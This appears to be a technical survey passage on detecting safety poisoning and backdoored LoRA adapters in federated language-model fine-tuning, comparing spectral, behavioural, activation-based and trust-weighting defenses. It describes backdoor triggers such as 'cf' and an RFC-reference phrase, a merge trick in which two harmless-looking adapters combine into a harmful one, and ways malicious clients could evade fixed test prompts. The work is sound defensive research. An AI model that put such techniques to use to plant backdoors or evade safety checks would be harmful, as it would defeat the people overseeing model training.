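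Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$ of the product $BA$. These measure how strongly the adapter acts along each of its main directions. Two of their statistics describe how concentrated the change is:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j, \quad \text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

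Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give $E = 0.8$ and $H = 0.64$, while 4, 3 and 3 give $E = 0.4$ and $H = 1.09$. A more concentrated change has a higher $E$ and a lower $H$.

The other three statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. Computing all five for each of four attention matrices in layer 21 gives 20 numbers per adapter, which go into a logistic regression.

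Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each detector then classified 100 new adapters without error, even though only 1% to 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data was poisoned. The most useful statistic was kurtosis for Llama, $E$ for Qwen and $H$ for Gemma.

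The signal was much stronger in late layers than in early ones. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, separability was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Tao and colleagues' probe uses only the first layer, and they give no comparison with later ones. Safety poisoning may be detectable in different layers from a backdoor, or the probe may be missing a stronger signal in later layers.

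Backdoors produce concentrated changes perhaps partly because they teach a single narrow response. An attacker might, for example, make the model output "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". In Llama adapters trained on more poisoned data, words related to "HACKED" ranked higher in the strongest direction of the weight change. Safety poisoning teaches the model to answer many different requests in many different ways, so it may not concentrate the change like this. But Zhang and colleagues found that different refusals push the weights in nearly the same directions, and unlearning refusals might too.

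Even for backdoors, concentration isn't a reliable sign. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 19 weight statistics on adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and several measures of concentration did little better than chance. The best statistic, which measured how much the size of the change varied across the adapted matrices, perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones.

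The same statistic barely worked on Qwen2.5 7B. A random backdoored adapter scored higher than a random clean one only 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was because each adapter started from random weights, and changing the seed could shift the statistic about 12 times as much as poisoning did on average. Other detectors may be less sensitive to such variation. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier classifier that also uses only the weights, transferred to adapter types, ranks and attacks outside its training data.

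### What changes inside a federation

Starting all clients from the same adapter should remove the variation between seeds that spoiled detection on the 7B model. A federated server can also simulate clients under nearly the same training settings, whereas a public site receives adapters trained with widely varying settings. The malicious clients in these federated experiments train entirely on harmful data, which should change the weights more recognisably than a few poisoned examples would.

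The server receives each adapter after only ten steps of local training, before it is finished. It also can't run a spectral test on the client's whole adapter, because most of that adapter came from the server, and even an honest client's adapter will contain any harm introduced by earlier merges. The server therefore has to test the change within the round, $B'A' - BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are the matrices it sent out and $B'$ and $A'$ are the ones it got back. This difference can have up to $2r$ nonzero singular values, compared with $r$ for a single adapter, so a detector calibrated on finished adapters would need recalibrating.

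Spectral statistics could still help a federated server, because they depend only on the product $BA$. Rewriting an adapter with the matrix $R$ therefore leaves them unchanged, though it can change the score from Tao and colleagues' probe. However, the statistics discard the direction of the weight change, which is all the probe uses. Combining the statistics with the probe might work better than either alone, but neither paper tests that.

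The server might also try to avoid labels. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares clients by how they change the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. The server keeps the latest changes from every client it has seen, so it can compare three current clients with many earlier ones. It measures how far each current client lies from the median, then checks whether one group or two better fits the distances. If two groups fit better, it merges only the clients in the group closer to the median.

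With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, this defense produced better language models than six older defenses. But the attackers in that test trained on wrong words, which conflicts with honest training in a way that safety poisoning may not. Standard LoRA also freezes the normalisation layers, so the server would have no changes to compare unless clients trained those layers too.

A federated server has less need than a public site to rely on weights alone. Safety poisoning affects how a model responds to ordinary harmful requests, so the server can write such requests and test for it. A backdoor is harder to test for because it stays hidden until someone finds its trigger.

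## What can the server learn by running each client's model on test prompts?

The server can run each client's model on harmful prompts to test directly whether that client's training has weakened the model's refusals. One hundred prompts are enough to detect a drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 50%, but not from 90% to 85%. The server can also check the model's internal activations without generating any text. In a test of 14 single models, however, this method failed to flag two that complied with nearly every harmful request.

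Nobody appears to have published a test of either check against safety poisoning in federated fine-tuning. Even the detector that Ma and colleagues introduced in October 2026 uses only changes to the adapter's weights. The evidence comes from older federated systems, a decentralised system built to stop a different attack, and adapters that researchers examined one at a time.

Federated learning researchers have run client models on test inputs before. In *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022), the server feeds a few validation images to each client's model and leaves outlier models out of the merge. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server generates synthetic data and measures each model's loss on it. One version flags every client whose loss isn't below the median, so it flags about half the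 clients even when all are honest.

### Comparing answers before and after a client's training

For a language model, the server would load a client's adapter into the frozen model, send it harmful requests and have a classifier judge the answers. It would do the same with the global adapter it sent out at the start of the round. The client started from that adapter, so a large difference in the answers must come from the client's training.

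This comparison doesn't need a majority of honest clients, which the common setup lacks in 18% of rounds. A client fails the test if its model stops refusing harmful prompts, no matter what the other clients did.

But a malicious update can lower the model's safety score only if the model still refuses some harmful requests. In one test by Ye and colleagues, the attacked model gave safe answers to fewer than 6% of harmful requests, so another malicious update could hardly lower the score. The server could then look for honest clients whose updates raise it.

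It is also unclear how far a malicious client can lower the refusal rate in a single round of ten training steps. Li and colleagues' attack removed much of the merged model's safety within five rounds, even though honest updates diluted the malicious ones, but their clients trained for about 50 steps per round.

The server should also compare models against a fixed reference, such as the original chat model. If the refusal rate fell by three percentage points per round, no single round would look suspicious, but the rate would fall 30 points in ten rounds.

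The choice of judge also affects which clients fail the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a harmfulness judge with a compliance judge on models fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because some safe answers weren't refusals. A server that counts only refusals could therefore flag an honest client whose model answers a dangerous-sounding question safely instead of refusing.

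### How many prompts are enough?

If a model refuses a share $p$ of harmful requests, the standard error of its measured refusal rate on $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a measured refusal rate is 3 points for a model that refuses 90% of the time and 5 points for one that refuses 50% of the time. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2} = 5.8$ points, so a 40-point drop is about seven standard errors and easy to detect. If the refusal rates are 90% and 85%, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, and chance could easily produce a 5-point drop. Detecting a drop that small 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, would take about 680 prompts per model.

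The server can do better by giving both models the same prompts and looking only at the answers that changed. Suppose refusals fell from 90 to 85 because five answers changed from refusal to compliance and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go toward compliance only one time in 32. If ten answers changed toward compliance and five toward refusal, the net drop would be the same, but at least ten of the 15 changes would go toward compliance by chance 15% of the time.

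The server also has to allow for the number of tests it runs. Over 100 rounds with three clients each, it tests 300 updates, about 210 of them from honest clients. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten of these honest updates. Requiring a drop of three standard errors would reduce the expected number of false alarms to below one, but with 100 unpaired prompts the server would ignore any drop smaller than about 13 points.

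The server should check refusal rates separately for each category of harmful instruction, because an overall average can hide a narrow attack. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) tests single adapters on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. If the categories were equal in size and a client lowered refusals in one of them from 90% to 10%, refusals in that category would drop from 27 out of 30 to 3 out of 30, but the overall rate would fall by only about 7 points.

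### What the test costs

With three clients per round, 100 prompts per client and answers of 128 tokens, 100 rounds require

$$3 \times 100 \times 128 \times 100 = 3.84 \text{ million}$$

generated tokens. A judge also has to read 30,000 answers. Testing the global adapter in every round adds 1.28 million tokens and 10,000 answers.

This testing is practical for a small federation. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per second, generating all 5.12 million tokens would take 43 minutes, while Tao and colleagues' full training run took 155 minutes. But the number of tokens grows with the number of clients per round, and with 50 clients, the client tests alone would require 64 million tokens.

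The server could start with 20 prompts per client and continue only when the result is unclear. Even with 20 prompts, a drop from 90% to 50% would be about three standard errors. The server could also generate shorter answers. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) searches for refusal phrases only in the first 250 characters, roughly 60 tokens, because refusals usually come early. A classifier that judges harm may need to see more.

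### Screening by behavior without a server

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of this kind of screening. Sixteen participants fine-tune a model without a central server, and each exchanges adapters with three neighbours. In the main experiments, one attacker trains its adapter to refuse ordinary requests that contain the word "BadMagic". Without a defense, its neighbours' models learn to refuse 48% to 63% of such requests, although the neighbours never trained on a poisoned example.

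The CHORUS defense gives each received adapter two tests. For the first, the receiver picks its own word, such as "Placid", and writes a prompt with three worked examples. Two are ordinary, and in the third the model refuses a request containing "Placid". The prompt ends with a new request that also contains the word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. The receivers reject the adapter if most of them see it refuse more than 25% of these prompts.

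This test builds on ICLScan, a method for single models. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), ICLScan detects backdoors almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries.

The second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. Receivers collect phrases that the adapter often produces, then measure how much more likely each phrase $y$ becomes when the prompt includes an example of it:

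$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{with example}) - \log p_\theta(y \mid \text{without})}{\text{number of tokens in } y}.$$

A model that has already memorised the phrase barely responds to the example. In one case, the value was 1.07 for the receiver's own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects any adapter whose ratio is below 0.1.

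Each test alone caught about nine in ten of the attacker's updates, and together they caught all of them while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, a defense that compares the directions and signs of weight changes, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. CHORUS made the whole process take three to four times as long, but a central server would need to test each adapter only once, rather than once for each of its three receivers.

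These results show that screening adapters by behavior can work in collaborative training, but the attack is nearly the reverse of safety poisoning. The attacker teaches the model one fixed refusal, a memorised sentence that a defender can look for, whereas safety poisoning teaches the model to give many different harmful answers.

The server could still borrow the idea of scoring text instead of generating it. For each harmful prompt, it could measure how likely the client's model is to give a standard refusal and compare that likelihood with the global model's. This takes one pass through the model per prompt and gives a finer measurement than a yes or no. But it can miss unsafe models, because a model can begin with a refusal and then answer anyway.

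### Reading activations instead of answers

Messenger's scanner checks whether a model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner finds the direction from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, then measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

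$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average position and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. A separation above 3.5 passes, while one below 2 suggests the model has no safety training. A second check compares the model with a trusted reference. The cosine similarity between their directions must exceed 0.8, and the separation must not change by more than 20%.

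Messenger tested the scanner by setting the thresholds on 13 models and classifying the fourteenth, repeating this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly. The measurements were imprecise, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4 units wide, more than the distance between the two thresholds.

Two models passed the first check despite complying with almost every harmful request. One was a fine-tuned Llama with a separation of 5.45 and a compliance rate of 97%, and the second check missed it too. The other was a Gemma model whose activations and weights had been edited to remove its refusals. Messenger counts it as caught by the second check, but it met both stated limits at the layer the scanner selected, where its similarity to the original was 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%.

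The scanner may well miss safety poisoning in the same way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harmfulness. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues could recognise harmful prompts from activations with up to 99% accuracy before the model began to answer. A poisoned model could therefore still represent harmful and harmless requests very differently while answering both.

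How far a model moves toward compliance may be a better signal. *DataShield* (2026) scores training examples by how far they shift a model's activations along a compliance direction. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples made models safer than they were before fine-tuning, while the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were generally more damaging than those chosen by other methods.

A federated server could measure a similar shift for each client. Let $u$ be a unit vector pointing from compliance toward refusal, and let $h_i$ be the model's activations on harmful prompt $i$. The average shift is

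$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u^\top\left(h_i^{\text{client}} - h_i^{\text{global}}\right),$$

and a negative value means that the client's training moved the model toward compliance. Messenger's separation score can miss this, because it stays the same if harmful and harmless prompts shift together. The server would also compare two closely related models on identical prompts, which should remove much of the noise. This is still a proposal, and the server would first have to check that $m$ predicts the model's actual answers.

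The nearest federated precedent is *CrowdGuard* (2022), which looks for backdoors. The server sends each client's model to other clients, which examine how its layers respond to their own data. They do this inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep the models confidential. This lets the server have models tested on realistic data without collecting it, but gives clients more work.

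### When the harm needs a trigger

To catch a backdoored adapter, the server could add possible triggers to its prompts, but it would have to guess well.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows how much the test depends on guessing the trigger. The attacked adapter classifies prompts as either benign or attempts to hijack a model. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, it learned to label every hijacking attempt benign if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95%.

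To detect a backdoor, the tester puts 21 phrases in front of known hijacking attempts and records how often each phrase makes the adapter call them benign. A backdoor shows up as one phrase that works much better than the rest, or as a high average rate across all the phrases. The tester didn't need the exact trigger, which was an RFC reference, because the adapter responded to nearly any RFC number. When the phrases included other RFC references, either measure separated all 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. When they included no RFC references, the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30, with no false alarms.

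Four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a test that flagged half of all clean adapters would still pass all four one time in 16. The actual test missed only weakly poisoned adapters, on which the attack itself was unreliable. However, the first measure failed completely on a different trigger, written as an administrator's override, when the test phrases didn't resemble that trigger.

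Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, avoid guessing by checking each prompt when a user sends it. LoRAScan watches the small set of values that the adapter's $A$ matrix produces from each token. If $M$ is the largest activation in a prompt and $\bar a$ is the average, the spike score is

$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right).$$

With $M = 10$, the score is 24 if the average is 1 and 11 if the average is 5, so a sharp spike scores higher than generally high activity. LoRAScan uses 40 ordinary prompts to find the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. It then rejects prompts that score unusually high on those matrices.

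Across 75 single adapters, it rejected 98.5% of prompts that contained a trigger and 3.4% of clean ones, taking about 30 milliseconds per prompt. Detection depended heavily on which matrices it monitored. It caught 81% of triggered prompts when it monitored all the matrices and 55% when it monitored a random 5% of them.

LoRAScan can't screen clients before a merge unless the server's prompts happen to contain the trigger. It would be more useful for protecting the finished model, although nobody has shown that the spikes survive averaging with honest adapters. It also does nothing about ordinary safety poisoning. Across the five jailbreak backdoors tested on DeepSeek, the backdoored models together answered 24.65% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, with or without LoRAScan.

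### When the harm appears only after merging

Two adapters can each pass every test and still produce a harmful model together. Suppose one malicious client sends a matrix $B = b$ with $A = 0$, and another sends $B = 0$ with $A = a$. Each product $BA$ is zero, so each client's model behaves exactly like the original. If the server averages the two clients' matrices separately, the merged adapter is

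$$\frac{b + 0}{2} \cdot \frac{0 + a}{2} = \frac{ba}{4},$$

which can be anything the attackers choose. A matrix full of zeros would be easy to spot, but subtler versions could exploit the same cross terms.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related danger with publicly shared adapters. An attacker trains a harmful adapter for one type of layer and merges it with someone else's useful adapter for another type. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the merge lowered the refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10% with little effect on the useful task, and testing the useful adapter alone would not have revealed the problem.

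The server can address both problems by testing the merged adapter before sending it out. If the adapter fails, the server can keep the previous one or repeat the merge with one client left out at a time. The merged adapter's answers can also serve as the baseline for the next round, so the test adds almost no computation. This test works even under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

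### When an honest client fails

Ordinary training can also weaken refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on school mathematics problems made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct substantially less safe, though training on harmful data did more damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety.

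The prompt test therefore shows that an update weakens refusals, but not whether the client meant harm. Such an update can make the merged model less safe whether or not the client is honest, so the server has reason to limit it in both cases. Banning the client is harder to justify, because a federation that expelled every honest client with specialised data would lose much of what it was set up to learn.

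To tell a poisoned update from an honest one, the server could train simulated honest clients on public data from the same field and measure how far their refusal rates fall. If medical training usually lowers the rate by 10 points and one hospital's update lowers it by 50, that update deserves investigation. The server could also watch which requests the model starts to answer. Honest medical training might make it answer more questions about lethal doses, but shouldn't make it more willing to write malware.

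### Why the prompts have to change

A malicious client that knows the test prompts can train its model to refuse those and answer everything else. AdvBench would make a poor permanent test because it has only 520 requests and anyone can download it. In CHORUS, Biswas and colleagues have each participant build prompts from private data that it never shares.

A server could use Ye and colleagues' method to generate new prompts in every round. One hundred prompts would take about ten requests to a language model. The server would also run the global adapter on the new prompts so that it could still compare answers to the same questions.

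New questions won't help much if they all look alike. An attacker could teach the model to refuse short, direct questions in English but comply when the same request is made in another language or as part of a story. The server should therefore vary the language and format of its prompts as well as their topics, and use enough prompts of each kind to notice when the model fails on only one kind.

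## How should suspicion of a client change its weight in the merge?

The server should cut a client's weight steeply only if its detector rarely flags honest clients. Tao and colleagues tested gentle and steep cuts in federations where three of ten clients were malicious. On Llama 3.1 8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the cuts raised the Rule score from 51.73 to between 84.42 and 91.92, with the steepest cut scoring highest. The score without an attack was 90.77. But when Ma and colleagues tested the steepest cut on other data, it scored only 53.38 after the first task, compared with 46.62 for plain averaging.

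### Adding trust to the average

Tao and colleagues multiply each client's FedAvg weight by a security factor $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} m_j w_j}\,\Delta\theta_{i,t}.$$

Suppose three clients hold equal amounts of data and have factors of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The factors add up to 1.95, so the clients get 49%, 46% and 5% of the merge instead of a third each.

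Only the ratios between the factors matter, because the shares always add up to 100%. A detector that wrongly lowers every honest client's factor by the same proportion therefore does little harm. Uneven mistakes do more harm, because one honest client then loses influence to the others.

Reducing a suspected client's weight is an older idea than federated language models. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) multiplied each client's share by an estimate of how often it sends good updates, based on counts of its good and bad ones. They also blocked a client permanently once they were 95% sure that at most half of its updates would be good. If each client starts with a notional two good updates and two bad ones, five bad updates in a row are enough to block it. If it starts with ten of each, it takes nine. They noted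 that low starting counts also make it easier to block an honest client.

*FLARE* (2025) uses the same kind of weighting rather than excluding clients outright, because this keeps the model diverse. It also caps the length of each update. Otherwise, a client whose share has been cut to 5% could regain most of its influence by sending an update ten times as large.

### Three ways to compute the factor

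Tao and colleagues' probe can score each of a client's ten training steps, the final update alone, or each step of a separate shadow adapter. Each version has its own formula for turning those scores into a security factor.

At the step level, the server keeps a running count of benign steps, $\alpha_i$, and malicious ones, $\beta_i$. When a new round adds $b_i$ benign and $f_i$ malicious steps, the server first shrinks the old counts by 5%:

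$$\alpha_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha_i + b_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta_i + f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}.$$

A client with five flagged steps in its first round and none in the next two has $\alpha = 24.0$ and $\beta = 4.5$, ignoring any starting counts, which gives a factor of 0.84. Without the decay, the factor would be 0.83. The decay makes little difference over so few rounds, and the server stops updating these factors after round 20, by which time it has drawn a typical client only six times.

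At the client level, the server converts the probe's score $s$ for the final update into a penalty and subtracts it from 1 to get a factor. Two S-shaped curves set the penalty, one for scores up to 0.8 and a harsher one above that. A score of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.98, a score of 0.8 gives 0.51, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.25. The server then averages these factors over all the rounds in which the client took part, so one bad round out of six lowers an honest client's average only a little. But even a client that always scores 1.0 keeps a factor of 0.13, so two such clients alongside one trusted client would still supply about a fifth of the merge.

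The shadow level is much harsher. If the probe flags a share $\rho_i$ of the client's steps in the current round, the factor is

$$w_i = (1 - \rho_i)^7.$$

The table compares the step and shadow formulas for one round, when the other two clients have no flagged steps.

| Flagged steps out of ten | Step-level factor | Share of merge | Shadow-level factor | Share of merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 33% |
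| 1 | 0.90 | 31% | 0.48 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 29% | 0.21 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

A single false alarm cuts an honest client's shadow-level factor to 0.48. A penalty this large makes sense only because the shadow-level probe almost never raised a false alarm in Tao and colleagues' tests. The step-level probe wrongly flagged up to 18% of honest steps, and raising the remaining 82% to the seventh power would give a factor of about 0.25. However, the shadow-level penalty doesn't carry over between rounds, so an honest client that loses influence in one round can regain it in the next.

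### When every client looks malicious

If all three clients have a factor of 0.02, each still gets a third of the merge, as under plain averaging. Tao and colleagues therefore skip the round and keep the old adapter when the average factor is below 0.2.

This rule seldom applies in the common setup, where all three clients are malicious in only one draw out of 120. With five malicious clients out of ten, all three would be malicious in one draw out of twelve. At the client level, three equally suspicious clients trigger a skip only if their factors correspond to probe scores above about 0.94.

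A round with two malicious clients and one honest one can usually go ahead. If the shadow-level factors are 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.33 and the honest client supplies the whole update. According to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), no merging rule can reliably tell honest updates from malicious ones when attackers are the majority, but that limit applies to servers that have only the current round's updates. It does not apply here because the probe adds outside information from its labelled training examples.

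A server without such a probe could instead skip rounds with too few clients. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, recommend a minimum that depends on the merging rule. For Krum, it is $2f + 3$ clients, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects in the round. With one expected attacker, the minimum is five clients, more than the common setup draws. They suggest holding updates back until enough have arrived. The common setup would then need two draws for every merge, so training would advance about half as fast.

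### How safe the merged model becomes

The table gives Rule scores when three of the ten clients are malicious. "Best older rule" is the highest score among the seven robust aggregation rules that Tao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Honest and malicious data | No attack | FedAvg | Best older rule | Step level | Client level | Shadow level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 90.77 | 51.73 | LASA, 61.73 | 88.85 | 84.42 | 91.92 |
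| | WildChat, BeaverTails | 84.81 | 49.42 | FoolsGold, 51.54 | 80.58 | 82.12 | 79.42 |
| | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 90.58 | 52.88 | Multi-Krum, 61.73 | 90.96 | 91.15 | 92.50 |
| | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 82.31 | 48.08 | Trimmed Mean, 48.65 | 81.35 | 80.00 | 79.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 97.69 | 60.77 | DnC, 80.58 | 70.38 | 69.04 | 97.88 |
| | WildChat, BeaverTails | 97.31 | 61.35 | DnC, 76.54 | 83.65 | 83.85 | 97.50 |
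| | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 97.50 | 59.42 | FLAME, 79.23 | 93.08 | 83.27 | 97.31 |
| | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 97.69 | 55.58 | FLAME, 73.85 | 97.69 | 97.31 | 97.69 |

On Llama, all three versions recovered most of the lost safety. With WildChat, they ended one to five points below the unattacked model. Some shortfall is expected even with a perfect filter, because the unattacked model learned from ten honest clients and a filtered one learns from seven.

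On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the step-level and client-level versions scored 70.38 and 69.04, about ten points below DnC, an older rule that needs no labelled examples. Plain averaging scored 77.69 when only two of the ten clients were malicious, so replacing one attacker with an honest client would have improved safety more than either version did.

Freezing the factors after round 20 may be partly to blame. If the probe misjudges a malicious client early on, that client keeps its undeserved weight for the remaining 80 rounds. By round 20, there is also about a one-in-three chance that the server has judged at least one of the ten clients on two rounds or fewer. The shadow level keeps updating its factors and came within 0.2 points of the unattacked score in all four Qwen tests. But its probe is also more accurate, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes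 from freezing.

The shadow level also worked against more attackers, at least by the Rule score. With five malicious clients out of ten, it kept Llama at 78.27 on WildChat and MaliciousGen. But the MD-Judge score was 36.73, compared with 52.69 for the unattacked model and 4.42 under plain averaging. Having only five honest clients to teach the model to refuse may explain some of the gap from the unattacked model.

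Helpfulness mostly held up. The one apparent exception is the step level on Llama with WildChat and BeaverTails, but the paper most likely swaps those scores with the ones for LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the step level's MT-1 was 3.02, compared with 3.95 for plain averaging. It stayed near 3 at every share of attackers, so this isn't random variation. With LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, the step level scored about a point higher than the other versions, again at every share. Other models scored about 4 when trained on WildChat and about 3 when trained on LMSYS-Chat, the reverse of the step level's pattern.

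### What the reweighting costs

All three versions lengthened training by only 3%, and the step and client levels used no extra GPU memory. The shadow level performed best but doubled memory use, so each client would need a 48-gigabyte GPU where a 24-gigabyte one was enough before. That may rule it out for a federation of small organisations.

### A detector that keeps learning

When a federation moves to a new kind of data, a probe trained on the old kind may not recognise attacks in the new one. Ma and colleagues designed Safe-FCL (October 2026) for this situation. It retrains the detector for each new task and tries to preserve what the detector learned before.

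To do this, the server finds the main directions of the inputs that reached each layer of the detector during earlier tasks, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$. If ordinary training would change the layer's weights $W$ by $D$, Safe-FCL removes the part of $D$ that acts along those directions:

$$W^{+} = W + D - (DU)U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are orthonormal, so $U^\top U = I$. Multiplying both sides on the right by $U$ gives $W^{+}U = WU$, so the layer's output does not change for any input made up of the protected directions.

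The detector can still forget, because its outputs can change for old inputs that lie partly outside those directions. After four tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.0 without the protection. When Ma and colleagues ran the tasks in another order, the detector forgot almost nothing.

Retraining also requires labelled honest and malicious updates for every new task, so the server has to guess what an attack on that task would look like. The guesses may not need to be exact, since the detector classified 96.6% of updates correctly on a fifth task, about discrimination and interpersonal harm, without retraining.

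### Separate weights for each module

Safe-FCL turns the detector's output into a client safety score $s_i$ in the same way as the shadow level, by raising the unflagged share of steps to a power. It then adjusts the client's influence separately in each module, meaning each weight matrix that has its own pair of $A$ and $B$ matrices:

$$g_{i,m} = \exp\left[-\lambda(1 - s_i)D_{i,m}\right].$$

$D_{i,m}$ measures how much client $i$'s change to module $m$ departs from earlier trusted updates in size and direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda = 1$ and a client has a safety score of 0.5, a module with $D_{i,m} = 2$ keeps 37% of its usual weight, and one with $D_{i,m} = 0.2$ keeps 90%. A client with a perfect safety score keeps its full weight in every module, however unusual its update.

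Unlike the client weights, these module weights don't have to add up to one, so a module changes less if every client's update to it is suspicious. This partly solves the problem of three equally low factors without skipping the round.

The module weights made little difference on the four main tasks. Without them, the final Rule score was 92.78, slightly higher than the full method's 92.54. But on the fifth task, the weights raised the score from 88.58 to 95.57, and from 88.34 to 93.94 with the other task order. A gain this large in both orders is less likely to be luck.

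### Testing Safe-FedLLM again

Ma and colleagues also tested all three of Tao and colleagues' versions on their own sequence of four tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same mix of clients. The tasks covered physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security, with 100 rounds each. This is the most informative test of those versions yet. The table gives the average Rule score over all the tasks learned so far.

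| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.62 | 59.67 | 45.53 | 53.79 |
| FLAME | 64.34 | 69.81 | 51.20 | 59.33 |
| Client level | 62.47 | 72.03 | 50.27 | 74.48 |
| Step level | 84.38 | 89.98 | 56.18 | 90.79 |
| Shadow level | 53.38 | 90.56 | 80.50 | 92.13 |
| Safe-FCL | 90.44 | 93.24 | 85.47 | 92.54 |

After the first task, the shadow level did worse than FLAME, one of the older rules. Forgetting can't explain this, because there was no earlier task to forget. The shadow level's detector classified only 75.3% of updates correctly on that task. If 70% of the updates were honest, as in the federation itself, a detector that accepted every update would have scored 70%.

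The data is a likely cause. Ma and colleagues used 34 public sources, and the largest, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains both safe and unsafe answers. A probe that partly relied on recognising datasets would probably do worse on such a mixture.

The topic mattered too. When digital security was the first task, the shadow level scored 91.38 after that task, and its lowest average at any stage was 85.73. Testing the defense only on digital security would not have revealed its failure on physical safety.

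The step level fell to 56.18 after the third task and recovered to 90.79 after the fourth. Its score on the first task's prompts also rose, from 47.55 to 92.54, even though the model was then training on digital security. In Li and colleagues' experiment, honest training after an attack barely restored safety. One difference is that Ma and colleagues' honest data included harmful requests with safe answers, so further training could teach refusals again. Anyone who used the model between the third and fourth tasks would still have had the less safe version.

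Safe-FCL's final lead over the shadow level is only 0.41 points, or 7 answers out of 1,716 (429 harmful prompts per task). The final scores are effectively tied, since the limited number of prompts alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In the other task order, the lead was 2.38 points, or 41 answers, which is more convincing but still comes from a single run of each method.

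The better argument for Safe-FCL is that its safety did not drop sharply at any stage. Its lowest average in the table is 85.47, compared with 53.38 for the shadow level and 56.18 for the step level. However, Safe-FCL's designers ran the comparison themselves and give no helpfulness scores, so it is unclear whether the steadier safety made the models less helpful.

### Honest clients with unusual data

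Reweighting can effectively exclude an honest client whose data differs from everyone else's. If the probe flags half of such a client's steps at the shadow level, its share of the merge drops to 0.4%. If that client is the only hospital in the federation, the shared model learns almost nothing from its records.

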